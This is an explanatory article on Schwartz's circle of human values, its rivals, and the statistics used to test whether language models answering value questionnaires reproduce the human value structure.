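# The structure of human values and its use as a yardstick for language models

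## What values are, how they are measured, and what coherence could mean

In psychology, a value is a broad goal, such as security, independence or the welfare of others, that a person treats as a guiding principle across situations. Most people hold many such goals at once and differ mainly in how they rank them. People who prize power tend to give less weight to caring for everyone, and those who prize novelty tend to give less to tradition. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz arranged the main values in a circle to show this pattern, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite.

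Researchers now give Schwartz's questionnaires to large language models and compare the answers with the pattern in human answers to judge whether the values a model expresses are coherent. How much they can learn from the comparison depends on what a value is, how a questionnaire turns answers into numbers, and which meaning of "coherent" they use, since the word covers at least four different properties.

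### Values, attitudes, norms and traits

Most of this research uses a definition from Schwartz's work of the 1990s. As Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021) repeat it, values are "transsituational goals, varying in importance", by which people or groups guide their lives. "Transsituational" means that the goal applies in many settings. Honesty, for example, can matter at work, in sport, in politics and among strangers. Values also involve emotion. Someone who prizes independence gets angry when others threaten it and despairs when unable to protect it.

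Values differ from attitudes and norms in being broader. An attitude is a judgment about a particular thing, such as a tax or a politician, and a norm is a rule about how to behave in a particular kind of situation. Values and personality traits are both broad and fairly stable, but Steinert (2023) writes in *Psychology and Value* that traits describe what people are like, while values describe what they find important. An untidy person, for example, can still think order is important. People also use their values to justify what they do, whereas a trait can at most explain it.

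Researchers who ignore these distinctions get misleading measurements. One popular survey scale, by the political scientist Ronald Inglehart, sorts people into "materialists" and "post-materialists" by the goals they choose for their country. Schwartz (2023), in *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, reports that the number of materialists changed substantially when researchers replaced the option "fighting rising prices" with "creating more jobs". The jobs option produced more materialists when unemployment was high, and the prices option produced more when inflation was high. The answers reflected the state of the economy at least as much as any lasting priority. A preference for free speech as a national goal is just as ambiguous, because it could come from a tolerant person or from an intolerant member of a fringe group who fears the government.

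### Ten values, later nineteen

Schwartz's theory distinguishes values by the goals behind them. In *Basic Human Values*, Schwartz derives ten such goals from three needs that every society faces: individuals' biological needs, the need to coordinate with others, and the need for groups to survive. He includes conformity, for example, because groups break down unless their members restrain impulses that hurt others. The table lists the ten values and the narrower values of a later version of the theory.

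| Value | What the person seeks | Narrower values in the later version |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | To think and act independently | Thought; action |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | Stimulation |
| Hedonism | Pleasure | Hedonism |
| Achievement | Success by the standards of one's society | Achievement |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Dominance; resources; face (protecting one's public image) |
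| Security | Safety and stability | Personal; societal |
| Conformity | To avoid upsetting others or breaking rules | Rules; interpersonal |
| Tradition | To keep the customs of a culture or religion | Tradition; humility |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people close to oneself | Caring; dependability |
| Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature | Concern; nature; tolerance |

No test can prove such a list complete, but Schwartz reported a reasonable attempt to find values it had missed. Researchers in 18 countries added items for values they thought the survey might be missing in their own culture, and the added items behaved like items for the existing ten values.

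*Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) split the broader values into 19 for practical reasons. In a study in Italy, Spain and Germany, people who valued the stability of society were much more likely to expect harm from immigration, but how much they valued their own safety did not predict this expectation. A single security score would have hidden the difference. Schwartz and colleagues regard any such division as a matter of convenience, like naming the colors on a color wheel, so studies with ten values and studies with 19 cover the same range of values.

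### From ranked lists to portraits

The older standard instrument is the Rokeach Value Survey, which the social psychologist Milton Rokeach developed in the 1970s. Respondents receive two lists of 18 values, one of end states such as equality and one of ways of behaving such as politeness, and rank each list by importance. Schwartz objected that Rokeach had chosen the items without a theory and had left out power and tradition. Smallenbroek, Leijen and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing Schwartz values framework using the Rokeach values survey*, add that some items, such as happiness, are emotional states. Items this short can also lose part of their meaning when their wording changes. For example, a large Dutch panel study that uses Rokeach's items replaces "family security" with "the family".

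Schwartz's first instrument, the Schwartz Value Survey, has 57 items (56 in an earlier version), each with a short explanation, such as "freedom (freedom of action and thought)". Respondents first choose their most and least important values, then rate all the values on a scale from −1 ("opposed to my values") to 7 ("of supreme importance"). Unlike a strict ranking, ratings allow two values to be equally important. Adolescents and people with little schooling had trouble with the abstract terms.

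The Portrait Values Questionnaire, or PVQ, avoids abstract terms and never mentions values at all. Each item describes a person by what matters to that person, and respondents say how much the person is like them. Schwartz and his colleagues produced three main forms:

- The 21-item form, built for the European Social Survey, measures the ten values with two-sentence portraits. A revision that *Revision and Cross-Cultural Adaptation of the Human Values Scale for Self-Completion Modes* (2025) describes has 20 shorter items in gender-neutral wording.
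- The 40-item form measures the same ten values with more portraits for most of them.
- The 57-item form, the PVQ-RR, measures the 19 narrower values with three one-sentence portraits each. One sentence is safer than two, because a respondent may agree with the first half of a portrait and not with the second.

*An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models* gives a typical PVQ-RR item: "It is important to her to care for nature." Respondents choose one of six answers, where 1 means that they see no likeness to the person described and 6 means that they see a strong one. Suppose a respondent gives the three nature items a 6, a 5 and a 4. Her score for universalism–nature is their average, (6 + 5 + 4) / 3 = 5. If she gives the three items about people who want to control others a 2, a 1 and a 3, her score for power–dominance is 2. Since some people give high ratings to everything, researchers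 usually subtract each respondent's average across all items before comparing people, which is called centering.

Some features of the PVQ are awkward to apply to a language model. In languages with gendered pronouns, people receive the version that matches their gender, so a researcher testing a model has to choose one. The response scale is also deliberately uneven, with two answers for "unlike me" and four for "like me", because people tend to see it as socially desirable to consider values important. Researchers would need to test whether models share this tendency.

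### What a correlation is

The human pattern consists of correlations between values. A correlation coefficient, written r, ranges from −1 to +1 and summarizes how two sets of scores vary together. It is positive when people who score high on one value tend to score high on the other, negative when they tend to score low on the other, and near zero when the scores have no straight-line relation.

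Take five imaginary people whose tradition scores are 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, and whose stimulation scores, in the same order, are 2, 1, 4, 3 and 5. Both averages are 3. The calculation starts from each person's distance from the average: the first person is 2 above it on tradition and 1 below it on stimulation. One multiplies the two distances for each person and adds up the products, then divides by a term that keeps the result between −1 and +1:

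r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²] = −8 / √(10 · 10) = −0.8

Here x and y are a person's two scores, x̄ and ȳ are the averages, and Σ means "add up over all the people". The result is a strong negative correlation, meaning that people in this group who value tradition more tend to value excitement less.

Real data are less tidy but can be interpreted in the same way. In the European Social Survey of 2002–3, more than 35,000 people said how far they agreed that gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. Schwartz found that agreement correlated negatively with valuing tradition and conformity and positively with valuing hedonism and universalism.

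If all five imaginary people raised their tradition score by one point, tradition would overtake stimulation in the group's value ranking, but r would stay at −0.8. The ranking and the structure are therefore separate, and a model can resemble people in one but not the other. Calculating this kind of correlation also requires several respondents whose scores differ, so a single completed questionnaire gives a ranking but no structure.

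### A language model as a respondent

A large language model is a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Further training turns this predictor into an assistant that follows instructions. The prompt is the text the model receives, such as a questionnaire item with instructions on how to answer. A session is one continuous exchange, in which everything said so far influences the next answer. A new session normally carries over nothing from earlier ones, unless the developers have added memory. A persona is the character the model plays during a session, whether a prompt describes it or the model takes it on by default.

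The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the software then draws a token at random according to those probabilities. Sampling temperature controls how random the draw is. Suppose a model is about to rate a portrait and assigns 70 percent to the answer 5, 20 percent to 4 and 10 percent to 6. At a temperature of 1, the software uses these probabilities unchanged. At 2, it flattens them to roughly 52, 28 and 20 percent. At 0, it always picks the most likely answer, so repeated runs give nearly identical results.

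When a language model answers a values questionnaire, it is not obvious what should count as a respondent. Five hundred people have different priorities, whereas five hundred runs of one prompt differ mainly through random sampling. If a researcher also asks each item in a separate session, this random variation is independent across items, so the correlations between values will be close to zero whatever the model's priorities are. If all the items share one session, earlier answers can influence later ones. Many researchers therefore introduce variation by giving the model a different persona for each questionnaire.

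### Four meanings of coherence

*Item agreement*, the most modest of the four, requires that items written to measure the same value receive similar answers. Psychologists usually report it as Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 as answers to the items rise and fall together more closely across respondents. Three items with an average correlation of 0.5 give an alpha of about 0.75. Schwartz and Cieciuch treated anything above 0.60 as satisfactory for a three-item value. *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) reports that people's answers give an average alpha of 0.72 for the 19 values of the PVQ-RR, but only 0.57 for the ten values of the 21-item form, whose few items deliberately cover different sides of a broad value. A low alpha on a short questionnaire is therefore weak evidence against a model. A high alpha can also mislead, because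 a model that agrees with every portrait in one session and rejects every portrait in the next will score well on each value without distinguishing between the values.

*Stability* means that the answers stay the same when the wording, item order, language or surrounding conversation changes. Of the four properties, it is closest to the definition of a value, which is supposed to hold across situations. Even so, Schwartz expects people's priorities at work or in the family to vary around their general ones. A fair test has to separate changes that give no reason to answer differently, such as reversing the order of the answer options, from changes that do. Stability is also not enough by itself, because a model that rates every portrait 5 under all conditions is stable but has no priorities.

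When researchers test whether a model reproduces Schwartz's circle, they are usually checking for *human-like structure*, meaning that values correlate across many personas as they do across many people. This is a property of the whole collection of personas and doesn't establish what any one of them would do. A model could pass because it has learned from human writing how traditionalists and thrill-seekers talk, which would reveal little about the model's own priorities. Failure is also ambiguous, since a model with steady priorities in its default persona might be bad at playing others.

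The most demanding property is a *match between stated values and choices*. A model might give top ratings to caring for nature and then, when a user asks for a waste disposal plan, recommend the cheapest and dirtiest option the law allows. One such choice proves little, because almost any action bears on several values at once. In Schwartz's example, going to church can serve tradition, conformity, security and benevolence at the expense of hedonism, self-direction and stimulation. According to *Understanding values* (Schwartz, 2022), the trade-off among competing values guides behavior, and people are rarely aware of it in everyday decisions. To test the match, researchers need many choices in which the same values conflict, and a questionnaire about values does not provide them.

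## Why some values should go together: Schwartz's circle and its rivals

Schwartz built his theory of value structure on the fact that almost any action serves some values at the expense of others. People who care a great deal about one goal should tend to care less about goals that regularly conflict with it, and more about goals that the same actions serve. The theory therefore makes more predictions that questionnaire answers can contradict than most competing theories of values do.

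### From human needs to a circle

The argument begins with three kinds of needs: biological needs, the need for coordination and the need for group survival. Schwartz (1994), in *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?*, traces each of the ten values to one or more of them. Hedonism and stimulation come from biological needs alone, and tradition from group survival alone. Self-direction comes from the individual's need for mastery and the need for some independence in dealing with others. Power, achievement and conformity come from coordination and group survival, while benevolence and security come from all three. Universalism appears only once people have contact with outsiders, recognize that groups depend on one another and notice that natural resources are scarce.

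This derivation helped Schwartz decide which values belonged on the list. He considered spirituality, the goal of finding meaning in life, as an eleventh value, but doubted that it followed from the three requirements and so suspected that some cultures would not recognize it. Spirituality items later formed their own group in only 42 percent of his samples.

But the three requirements can't explain the order around the circle. Achievement and conformity have the same two sources, yet they lead people to act in conflicting ways. Schwartz explains the order by what happens when people act on their values. Seeking personal success tends to get in the way of helping others, so achievement conflicts with benevolence. Accepting inherited customs leaves less room for novelty, so tradition conflicts with stimulation. Benevolence and conformity are compatible, because both lead people to behave in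 ways their close group approves of.

These conflicts arise within single acts. As Schwartz points out, people pursue competing values through different acts, at different times and in different settings. A lawyer can compete hard for promotion all week and look after a sick neighbor on Sunday. Conflicting acts therefore do not necessarily lead to opposed priorities, since a person could value both goals and pursue them in turn. Elsewhere Schwartz describes a process that could connect the two, in which people usually come to care more about goals they can readily attain and less about goals their circumstances block. Workers whose jobs leave them free to choose, for instance, come to value self-direction more and conformity less. Power and security are exceptions, since people value them more when they lack them.

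So the argument supports a tendency across many people, but it gives little reason to call one person incoherent for valuing both power and universalism highly. It also applies only indirectly to language models, since a model has no biological needs and doesn't need a group to survive.

### Around the circle

The table starts at self-direction and lists the motive that Schwartz assigns to each pair of neighbors.

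| Neighbors | Shared motive |
|---|---|
| Self-direction and universalism | Reliance on one's own judgment, and ease with diversity |
| Universalism and benevolence | Concern for others over selfish interests |
| Benevolence and conformity | Behavior that promotes close relationships |
| Benevolence and tradition | Devotion to one's own group |
| Conformity and tradition | Putting social expectations above oneself |
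| Tradition and security | Keeping the social arrangements that make life certain |
| Conformity and security | Protecting order and harmony in relationships |
| Security and power | Controlling relationships and resources to ward off uncertainty |
| Power and achievement | Social superiority and esteem |
| Achievement and hedonism | Self-centered satisfaction |
| Hedonism and stimulation | Pleasant excitement |
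| Stimulation and self-direction | Interest in novelty and mastery |

A simple ring of ten values would have ten such pairs. The table has 12 because tradition and conformity share one slice of the circle, with tradition farther from the center. Both involve putting social expectations first, but conformity concerns the expectations of parents, teachers or bosses, which may change, while tradition concerns customs fixed in the past. Schwartz moved tradition to the outside after survey results contradicted an earlier version of the theory.

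The slices form four higher-order values in two opposing pairs. The first pair is openness to change (self-direction and stimulation) and conservation (security, conformity and tradition). It contrasts people who want to think for themselves and try new things with those who want restraint, order and stability. The second pair is self-enhancement (power and achievement) and self-transcendence (universalism and benevolence), which contrasts one's own success and dominance with the welfare of others. Hedonism belongs partly to openness to change and partly to self-enhancement.

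Power and security are neighbors on Schwartz's circle even though power mainly concerns a person's own interests and security mainly concerns relations with others. Schwartz's explanation is that both are ways of coping with anxiety. People seek security, tradition and conformity to avoid threats, and power to control them. Self-direction, universalism and benevolence express motives that are relatively free of anxiety. Achievement belongs partly to both groups, because meeting social standards can calm a person's worries and also confirm a sense of competence.

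### Nineteen values on the same circle

Because neighboring motives on the circle blend into one another, Schwartz in 1992 called his own division of it "arbitrary" and expected that a better one might replace it. Twenty years later, he and his colleagues revised it to 19 values. They looked for parts of each value's definition that might be distinct values, then checked their guesses against maps of people's answers from 344 samples in 83 countries and against earlier statistical studies of which items vary together.

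Some guesses held up, including the split of self-direction into independence of thought and independence of action. Only independence of thought accounted for the known link between self-direction and the personality trait of openness. Other guesses failed, including a split of stimulation into the excitement, novelty and challenge mentioned in its definition, because the items for all three stayed together. Among the narrower values, face (public image) lies on the border between power and security, and humility lies on the border between conservation and self-transcendence. The case for splitting dependability from caring was weak, and Schwartz and colleagues kept the split only to test it.

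The finer division allows more specific predictions. Independence of thought should sit next to tolerance and conflict most with tradition, which limits what people may believe. Independence of action should sit next to stimulation and conflict most with obedience to rules. However, the order of some values is uncertain. In more than half of the maps from the earlier portrait questionnaire, caring for nature appeared on the conservation side of benevolence, near what later became humility. Schwartz and colleagues also allow that the distances between neighbors may be unequal, so values drawn opposite each other are not necessarily the ones that conflict most.

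Neighboring values that trade places or blend together are weak evidence against the theory, since it predicts some overlap between them, but a value that turns up on the far side of the circle is a serious problem. Because Schwartz and his colleagues have adjusted the local order to fit their data, finding close neighbors in their predicted positions is less impressive than finding opposites in theirs.

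### What the circle predicts

Universalism's correlations with other values should fall step by step in both directions around the circle and be lowest on the far side. The same should hold for every other value. Steinmetz, Isidor and Baeuerle trace the formal version of this pattern to work by Louis Guttman in 1954. If one lists the values in circular order along both edges of a correlation table, the correlations shrink and then grow again as one moves away from the diagonal.

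Many simpler patterns fail this test. If people differed only in how selfish they were, power and achievement would oppose universalism and benevolence, but tradition and stimulation would not oppose each other. A set of personas that varied only from kind to ruthless would fail in the same way, because the circle requires two separate oppositions.

Opposing values should also correlate negatively, but in raw ratings they often don't. Some people rate nearly everything as important, which by itself creates positive correlations. In Schwartz's survey data, more than 80 percent of the correlations among the 56 items were typically positive. This habit can hide a real conflict between values. Valerie Braithwaite measured two sets of goals for society, one about international harmony and equality and the other about national strength and order. Schwartz's theory treats these as opposing values,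 universalism and security, yet they correlated positively in all three of her samples, at 0.12, 0.23 and 0.38.

Schwartz argued that the two sets of goals still conflicted. In every case Braithwaite reported, they were related in opposite ways to political attitudes, protest and voting. In Schwartz's own data, universalism and security also showed weak positive correlations, which became negative once he corrected for the rating habit. His explanation is plausible, but centering lowers correlations by arithmetic alone, so a few negative ones are weak evidence unless they appear between the values he expected to conflict.

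The circle also constrains how values relate to things outside it, such as a vote, a habit or an opinion. A researcher first works out which value should correlate most positively with the outside variable and which most negatively. The correlations of the other values should then decline steadily along both sides of the circle, from the first value to the second.

A study of 151 Jewish schoolteachers in Israel shows how this works. The outside variable was their readiness for social contact with Israeli Arabs. Schwartz and his colleague Lilach Sagiv expected universalism to have the most positive correlation, because it includes tolerance of people who live differently. They expected tradition to have the most negative one, because contact exposes people to rival customs. Power and achievement should matter little, since the two groups rarely competed for the same jobs and status. Going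 around the circle from universalism, the correlations were:

- universalism 0.40, self-direction 0.32, stimulation 0.12, hedonism 0.10, achievement 0.12
- power 0.05, security −0.31, tradition −0.41, conformity −0.19, benevolence 0.13

Only achievement is slightly out of order. The seven values the researchers expected to matter accounted for 39 percent of the differences between teachers in readiness.

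Other researchers turned this into a stricter prediction. Zacharopoulos (2016) describes the expected pattern as a sine wave, the smooth curve that rises and falls once per trip around the circle. In symbols:

r(θ) = m + A · cos(θ − θ₀)

Here θ is a value's angle on the circle, θ₀ is the angle of the peak, A is the height of the wave and m is the average correlation. If A is 0.4 and m is 0, the correlation is 0.4 at the peak, 0 a quarter of the way around and −0.4 on the opposite side.

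A sine wave requires more than a steady decline, because its lowest point must be directly opposite its highest. In the teachers' answers, the correlation is highest for universalism and lowest for tradition, but these values aren't opposite each other. They are two places apart in one direction around the circle and seven in the other. The correlations therefore support Schwartz's rule about order better than the exact curve.

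For a long time researchers judged such waves by eye or with makeshift rules. In *Detecting Sinusoidal Patterns from Circumplex Models of Psychological Constructs*, Hanel, Zacharopoulos and colleagues (2018) built an index of how closely a set of correlations follows a sine wave. They found adequate to very good fits in data from the European Social Survey. *The genetics of neuroticism and human values* gives a more mixed result. A genetic score for neuroticism, the tendency to feel anxious and low, followed the wave across the ten values. A direct measure of the trait did so reliably only after the researchers left out benevolence, which is weak support because they dropped that value after seeing that it didn't fit the curve.

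### What the rival theories predict

Other theories cover much of the same ground as the circle but predict less about which of a person's values should conflict.

| Theory | What it describes | Structure |
|---|---|---|
| Schwartz's circle | Individuals | Ten or 19 values in circular order, with conflicts across the circle |
| Rokeach's value survey | Individuals | Two lists of 18 values, which each person ranks |
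| Gouveia's functional theory | Individuals | Six groups of values in a grid of two needs by three kinds of goal |
| Moral Foundations Theory | Individuals' moral judgments | Five or more moral concerns, usually in two clusters |
| Inglehart and Welzel's map | Societies | Two dimensions: traditional versus secular-rational, and survival versus self-expression |
| Hofstede's dimensions | Countries | Four dimensions, later six, such as individualism versus collectivism |

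Rokeach held that all people share the same 36 values, which he split into two lists of 18, and differ in how they rank them. A person can rank each list in about 6.4 quadrillion ways, and Rokeach's theory gives no reason to call any of these rankings incoherent. It also doesn't rule out any pattern of correlations across respondents. A researcher could still test whether a respondent's ranking is stable by asking for it twice.

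The evidence favors Schwartz's circle over the structure Rokeach did propose. Rokeach argued that political ideologies differ along two independent dimensions, freedom and equality. On the circle, freedom belongs to self-direction and equality to universalism, which are neighbors, so the two should correlate positively. Schwartz cites a study that measured both with longer scales and found a correlation of 0.43. Schwartz and Wolfgang Bilsky also found a circular structure in Rokeach's own survey, which was their starting point in developing the theory, according to Smallenbroek and colleagues.

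Moral Foundations Theory, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues developed, has a similar limitation. Its best-known version lists care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. It predicts that political liberals will rely mostly on care and fairness, while conservatives will give weight to all five. This describes how groups differ, but it doesn't imply that a person who cares more about loyalty will care less about fairness. The theory also leaves out goals that are not especially moral, such as pleasure, novelty and personal success.

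Theories about countries raise a different problem, because a pattern across countries need not hold among the people in them. For example, three countries might have average scores on two values of 2 and 2, 3 and 3, and 4 and 4, which gives a correlation of +1 across countries. Within each country, people who score a point above the national average on the first value might score a point below it on the second, which gives a correlation of −1. A researcher who used the country pattern to predict how the two values are related among people in one country would get the direction wrong.

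Geert Hofstede, who derived his dimensions from surveys of IBM employees, argued that they exist only at the level of countries, although other researchers have since built scales for individuals. Schwartz uses a separate set of seven dimensions, including hierarchy, harmony and egalitarianism, to compare cultures. Similarly, a researcher who compares the average answers of 20 language models is treating each model like a country, and learns little about how values vary among a single model's personas.

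Inglehart's scale is an intermediate case, since it can classify individuals as well as societies. Schwartz gave the four-item version and his own survey to 11 samples in seven countries to see where Inglehart's items fell on the circle. Across the samples, people who chose the materialist item about maintaining law and order tended to value conformity and security more, and stimulation, self-direction and hedonism less. In nine samples, people who chose either post-materialist item tended to value self-direction and universalism more, and power and security less. Inglehart's single dimension therefore mixes two slightly different oppositions, and it hardly touches benevolence. Wording tied to politics was also a problem again. In Israel, people who favored conservation values were most in favor of giving citizens more say in government, possibly because they hated the government's policies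 at the time.

The closest rival is the psychologist Valdiney Gouveia's functional theory. It sorts values by whether they serve survival or thriving, and by whether they guide personal goals, social goals or "central" goals, which lie between the other two. Power, prestige and success, for example, serve survival and guide personal goals, while affection, belonging and support serve thriving and guide social goals. Unlike Rokeach's lists, this grid implies an order, in which personal and social goals should lie at opposite ends.

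Schwartz objected that Gouveia's theory was not really distinct from his own, and the two do overlap heavily. In *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models*, scores for Gouveia's group of obedience, religiosity and tradition correlated at 0.71 with Schwartz's tradition. On a two-dimensional map of both sets of values, most of Gouveia's groups fell near the Schwartz values they most resemble. The main exception was the group of beauty, knowledge and maturity, which fell near stimulation. The map fitted the data poorly, however, and adding a third dimension, which probably reflected the two surveys' different question formats, improved the fit. Gouveia's scheme also has no explicit place for self-direction, one of the main poles of Schwartz's circle, so it offers a coarser test of whether independence and obedience are opposed.

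### Seven measures compared

In that 2018 study, researchers set out to find which measure of values best predicts what people do. They gave seven instruments to 271 psychology students at Cardiff University. Five were the PVQ-RR, Inglehart's items, and the questionnaires of Gouveia, Rokeach and Hofstede. The other two were an updated version of a 1931 survey that sorts people into six types, such as "theoretical" and "economic", and a task in which students divided points between themselves and a stranger.

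The main analysis left out four of the seven surveys. Hofstede's had a Cronbach's alpha of at most 0.29, which would make sense if its items correlate across countries but not across individuals. The updated 1931 survey had an alpha of only 0.26, and the two parts of Inglehart's scale correlated at just 0.36. Rokeach's survey was left out because its items overlapped too much for the analysis to separate their effects. Rankings carry this risk because the first 17 places on a list determine the last. The values of the PVQ-RR had alphas between 0.59 and 0.87, and Gouveia's six groups had alphas between 0.56 and 0.69.

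The students also reported how often they had helped others, how they had felt in recent weeks and how often they did things like turning off unused lights. The researchers calculated how much of the difference between students each measure could account for, correcting for the number of scores it used. They had complete data for 236 students, 212 of them women.

| Measure | Helping others | Mental health | Environmental habits |
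|---|---|---|---|
| PVQ-RR | 14% | 16% | 23% |
| Gouveia's survey | 6% | 3% (not statistically significant) | 8% |
| Dividing points | Under 1% | Under 1% | 2% |

Adding Gouveia's values to the PVQ-RR barely improved any of the predictions, while adding the PVQ-RR to Gouveia's values improved all three. However, when the researchers kept only the scores that individually correlated with the outcome, Gouveia's group of beauty, knowledge and maturity somewhat improved the prediction of helping, and the points task slightly improved the prediction of environmental habits.

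The most surprising result is that students who shared points reported helping others no more often than students who didn't. The researchers had expected the points task to predict helping best, because sharing points is itself a small act of generosity. A single kind of choice may not predict behavior in general very well, and people may not report their own good deeds accurately.

The result is stronger evidence for the PVQ-RR as an instrument than for the circle. A questionnaire with 19 separate scores can predict well even if the theory about their order is wrong, and the researchers did not test whether the correlations formed a wave. The correlations they printed for environmental habits do roughly form one. Caring for nature has a correlation of 0.48, partly because the questions are so similar, and the other two universalism values are at 0.22. Self-direction and stimulation come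 next, at 0.13 to 0.16, and hedonism, achievement and power lie between −0.03 and 0.03. On the other side of universalism, the two benevolence values break the pattern. At 0.11 and 0.07, they are lower than both of their neighbors, universalism and humility. Only one of the 19 correlations is negative, but the researchers averaged each value's items without centering the scores.

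## How answers become a circle, and how likeness to it is scored

Schwartz's circle is a drawing of correlations, and researchers produce it through a series of calculations. Any of these can strengthen or distort the pattern, so a model's score depends partly on the method. Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, used a typical version. They gave the PVQ-RR to six language models, 300 times for each type of prompt, and compared the results with answers from 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups. The full procedure has seven steps:

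1. Average the three items for each value, which turns 57 answers into 19 scores.
2. Center each respondent by subtracting that respondent's average rating from all 19 scores.
3. Correlate every pair of values across respondents. Nineteen values make 171 pairs.
4. Convert the correlations into distances, so that values that rise and fall together are close.
5. Draw the values as points on a flat map that matches these distances as well as possible. This is multidimensional scaling, or MDS.
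6. Lay the map over the one for human answers, using Procrustes analysis.
7. Add up the mismatch that remains.

The procedure can fail at the third step. At a temperature of 0, one model gave some values the same score in every run, so Rozen and colleagues couldn't calculate correlations for them. They mention centering only for their ranking of values, not for the correlations.

### A worked example with four values

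Suppose four people rate the four higher-order values on a six-point scale. The columns follow the order of the circle, with 90 degrees between neighbors.

| Person | Openness to change | Self-transcendence | Conservation | Self-enhancement | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| D | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

A and C give higher ratings overall than B and D, so even opposite values correlate positively in the raw ratings, at 0.33, while neighboring values correlate at 0.67.

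Centering removes the difference in level. Across the four people, the centered scores are 1, 0, −1 and 0 for openness and −1, 0, 1 and 0 for conservation. These two values now correlate at −1, as do self-transcendence and self-enhancement, and all neighboring values correlate at 0. This is the ideal circle, in which the correlation between two values equals the cosine of the angle between them (cos 180° = −1 and cos 90° = 0).

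The usual formula for turning a correlation into a distance is:

d = √(2(1 − r))

It comes from treating each value's scores as a list of coordinates, with one coordinate per person. If each list is shifted to average 0 and rescaled so that its squares add up to 1, the squared distance between two lists is 1 + 1 − 2r. Neighbors in the example are therefore √2, or about 1.41, apart, and opposites are 2 apart. These are the side and diagonal lengths of a square whose corners lie on a circle of radius 1.

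The raw correlations give distances of 0.82 and 1.15. The diagonal is again √2 times the side, so the raw ratings also produce a square, which is smaller but has the values in the same order. Centering changes the sign of two correlations but not the shape of the map. Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, expected roughly this in real data, because MDS uses the distances between values, and a rating habit that raises all the correlations together mainly moves the values closer to one another.

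### What centering does by itself

After centering, each respondent's scores add up to zero, so a high score on one value has to come with lower scores elsewhere. This alone determines the average correlation. If there are k values, all with the same variance s², and r̄ is the average correlation between them, then the variance of their sum must be zero:

0 = k·s² + k(k − 1)·r̄·s², so r̄ = −1/(k − 1)

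The average correlation between pairs of values is −0.33 for four values, −0.11 for ten and about −0.06 for 19. In the worked example, four pairs correlate at 0 and two at −1, so the average is −0.33.

If a computer fills in ten value scores at random and a researcher centers them, every pair of values will correlate at about −0.11. The correlations in an ideal circle of ten values also average −0.11, because the cosines of equally spaced angles add up to zero. The average therefore can't show whether the values form a circle. That depends on which pairs lie above the average and which lie below. In the ideal circle, neighbors correlate at 0.81 and opposites at −1.

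Real correlations can follow the right order and still be much weaker than this. *Value Faces* (2026) reports ratings of the values expressed in 5,869 stretches of conversation from 79 chat logs. The average correlation was 0.26 for values one step apart on the circle, and 0.09, 0.03, −0.10 and −0.17 for values two, three, four and five steps apart. The researchers centered these ratings in a milder way, by removing each participant's overall level rather than the average of each set of ratings. This doesn't force the correlations to average −0.11, and they average slightly above zero.

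The same arithmetic applies to some work on embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent the meaning of a text. Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2025), in *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items*, computed an embedding for each PVQ-RR item and found that the raw lists lacked the negative correlations Schwartz's theory requires. Negative correlations appeared after they subtracted the average of all 57 lists from each one. This is the same operation as centering, if each position in the list is treated as a respondent. The subtraction makes sense because the items share a lot of wording that has nothing to do with their values. As with ratings, though, the evidence is in which values ended up opposed.

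### Drawing the map

Four values on an ideal circle fit perfectly on a flat map, but the 171 distances among 19 real values almost never do. An MDS program starts with some layout and moves the points until no small change improves the match. The usual measure of the remaining error is called Stress:

Stress = √[Σ(d̂ − d)² / Σd²]

Here d is the distance between two points on the map, d̂ is the distance implied by the data, and the sums run over all pairs. A Stress of 0 means the map fits the data perfectly. Borg and Bardi used ordinal MDS, as did Pellert and colleagues. This method fits only the order of the distances, so a pair of values with a lower correlation should be farther apart, but how much farther doesn't matter.

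A round map is weak evidence that values form a circle. Suppose four values have no structure, so that after centering every pair correlates at −0.33 and all the distances are equal. Four points can be equally far from one another only as the corners of a triangular pyramid, which doesn't fit on a flat sheet. If MDS tries to match the distances themselves, the best compromise is a square, with a Stress of about 0.17. The data don't determine which values share a side and which lie across the diagonal. The evidence for Schwartz's theory is that the values appear in the predicted order in sample after sample.

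### Raw or centered ratings?

Schwartz favors centering because trade-offs between values guide behavior and because some people rate nearly everything highly. Borg and Bardi cite a similar problem in personality research, where the answers of people with little schooling fit the standard five-trait model only after researchers corrected for each person's average rating.

Borg and Bardi compared raw and centered ratings in six samples. For each, they drew one unconstrained map and one with the ten values forced onto a perfect circle. The table gives the Stress of each map.

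| Sample | Free map, raw | Free map, centered | Perfect circle, raw | Perfect circle, centered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 327 British psychology students | 0.078 | 0.128 | 0.195 | 0.155 |
| 69 students in Britain | 0.074 | 0.086 | 0.165 | 0.106 |
| 2,261 British residents | 0.053 | 0.059 | 0.082 | 0.070 |
| 151 US adults | 0.039 | 0.046 | 0.076 | 0.059 |
| 75 students in Iran | 0.096 | 0.139 | 0.229 | 0.153 |
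| 54,673 adults in 29 European countries | 0.038 | 0.039 | 0.101 | 0.045 |

In all six samples, centered ratings fitted a perfect circle better than raw ratings did. In the European sample, forcing the values onto a circle raised the Stress from 0.038 to 0.101 with raw ratings, but only from 0.039 to 0.045 with centered ones. In the free maps, which don't force the values onto a circle, raw ratings fitted better, with lower Stress in every sample. Borg and Bardi predicted that centering would lower Stress in general and describe their predictions as supported, but their free maps contradict that prediction.

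If a researcher centers a model's answers but compares them with raw human answers, the model's answers may look more circular than people's purely because of the centering.

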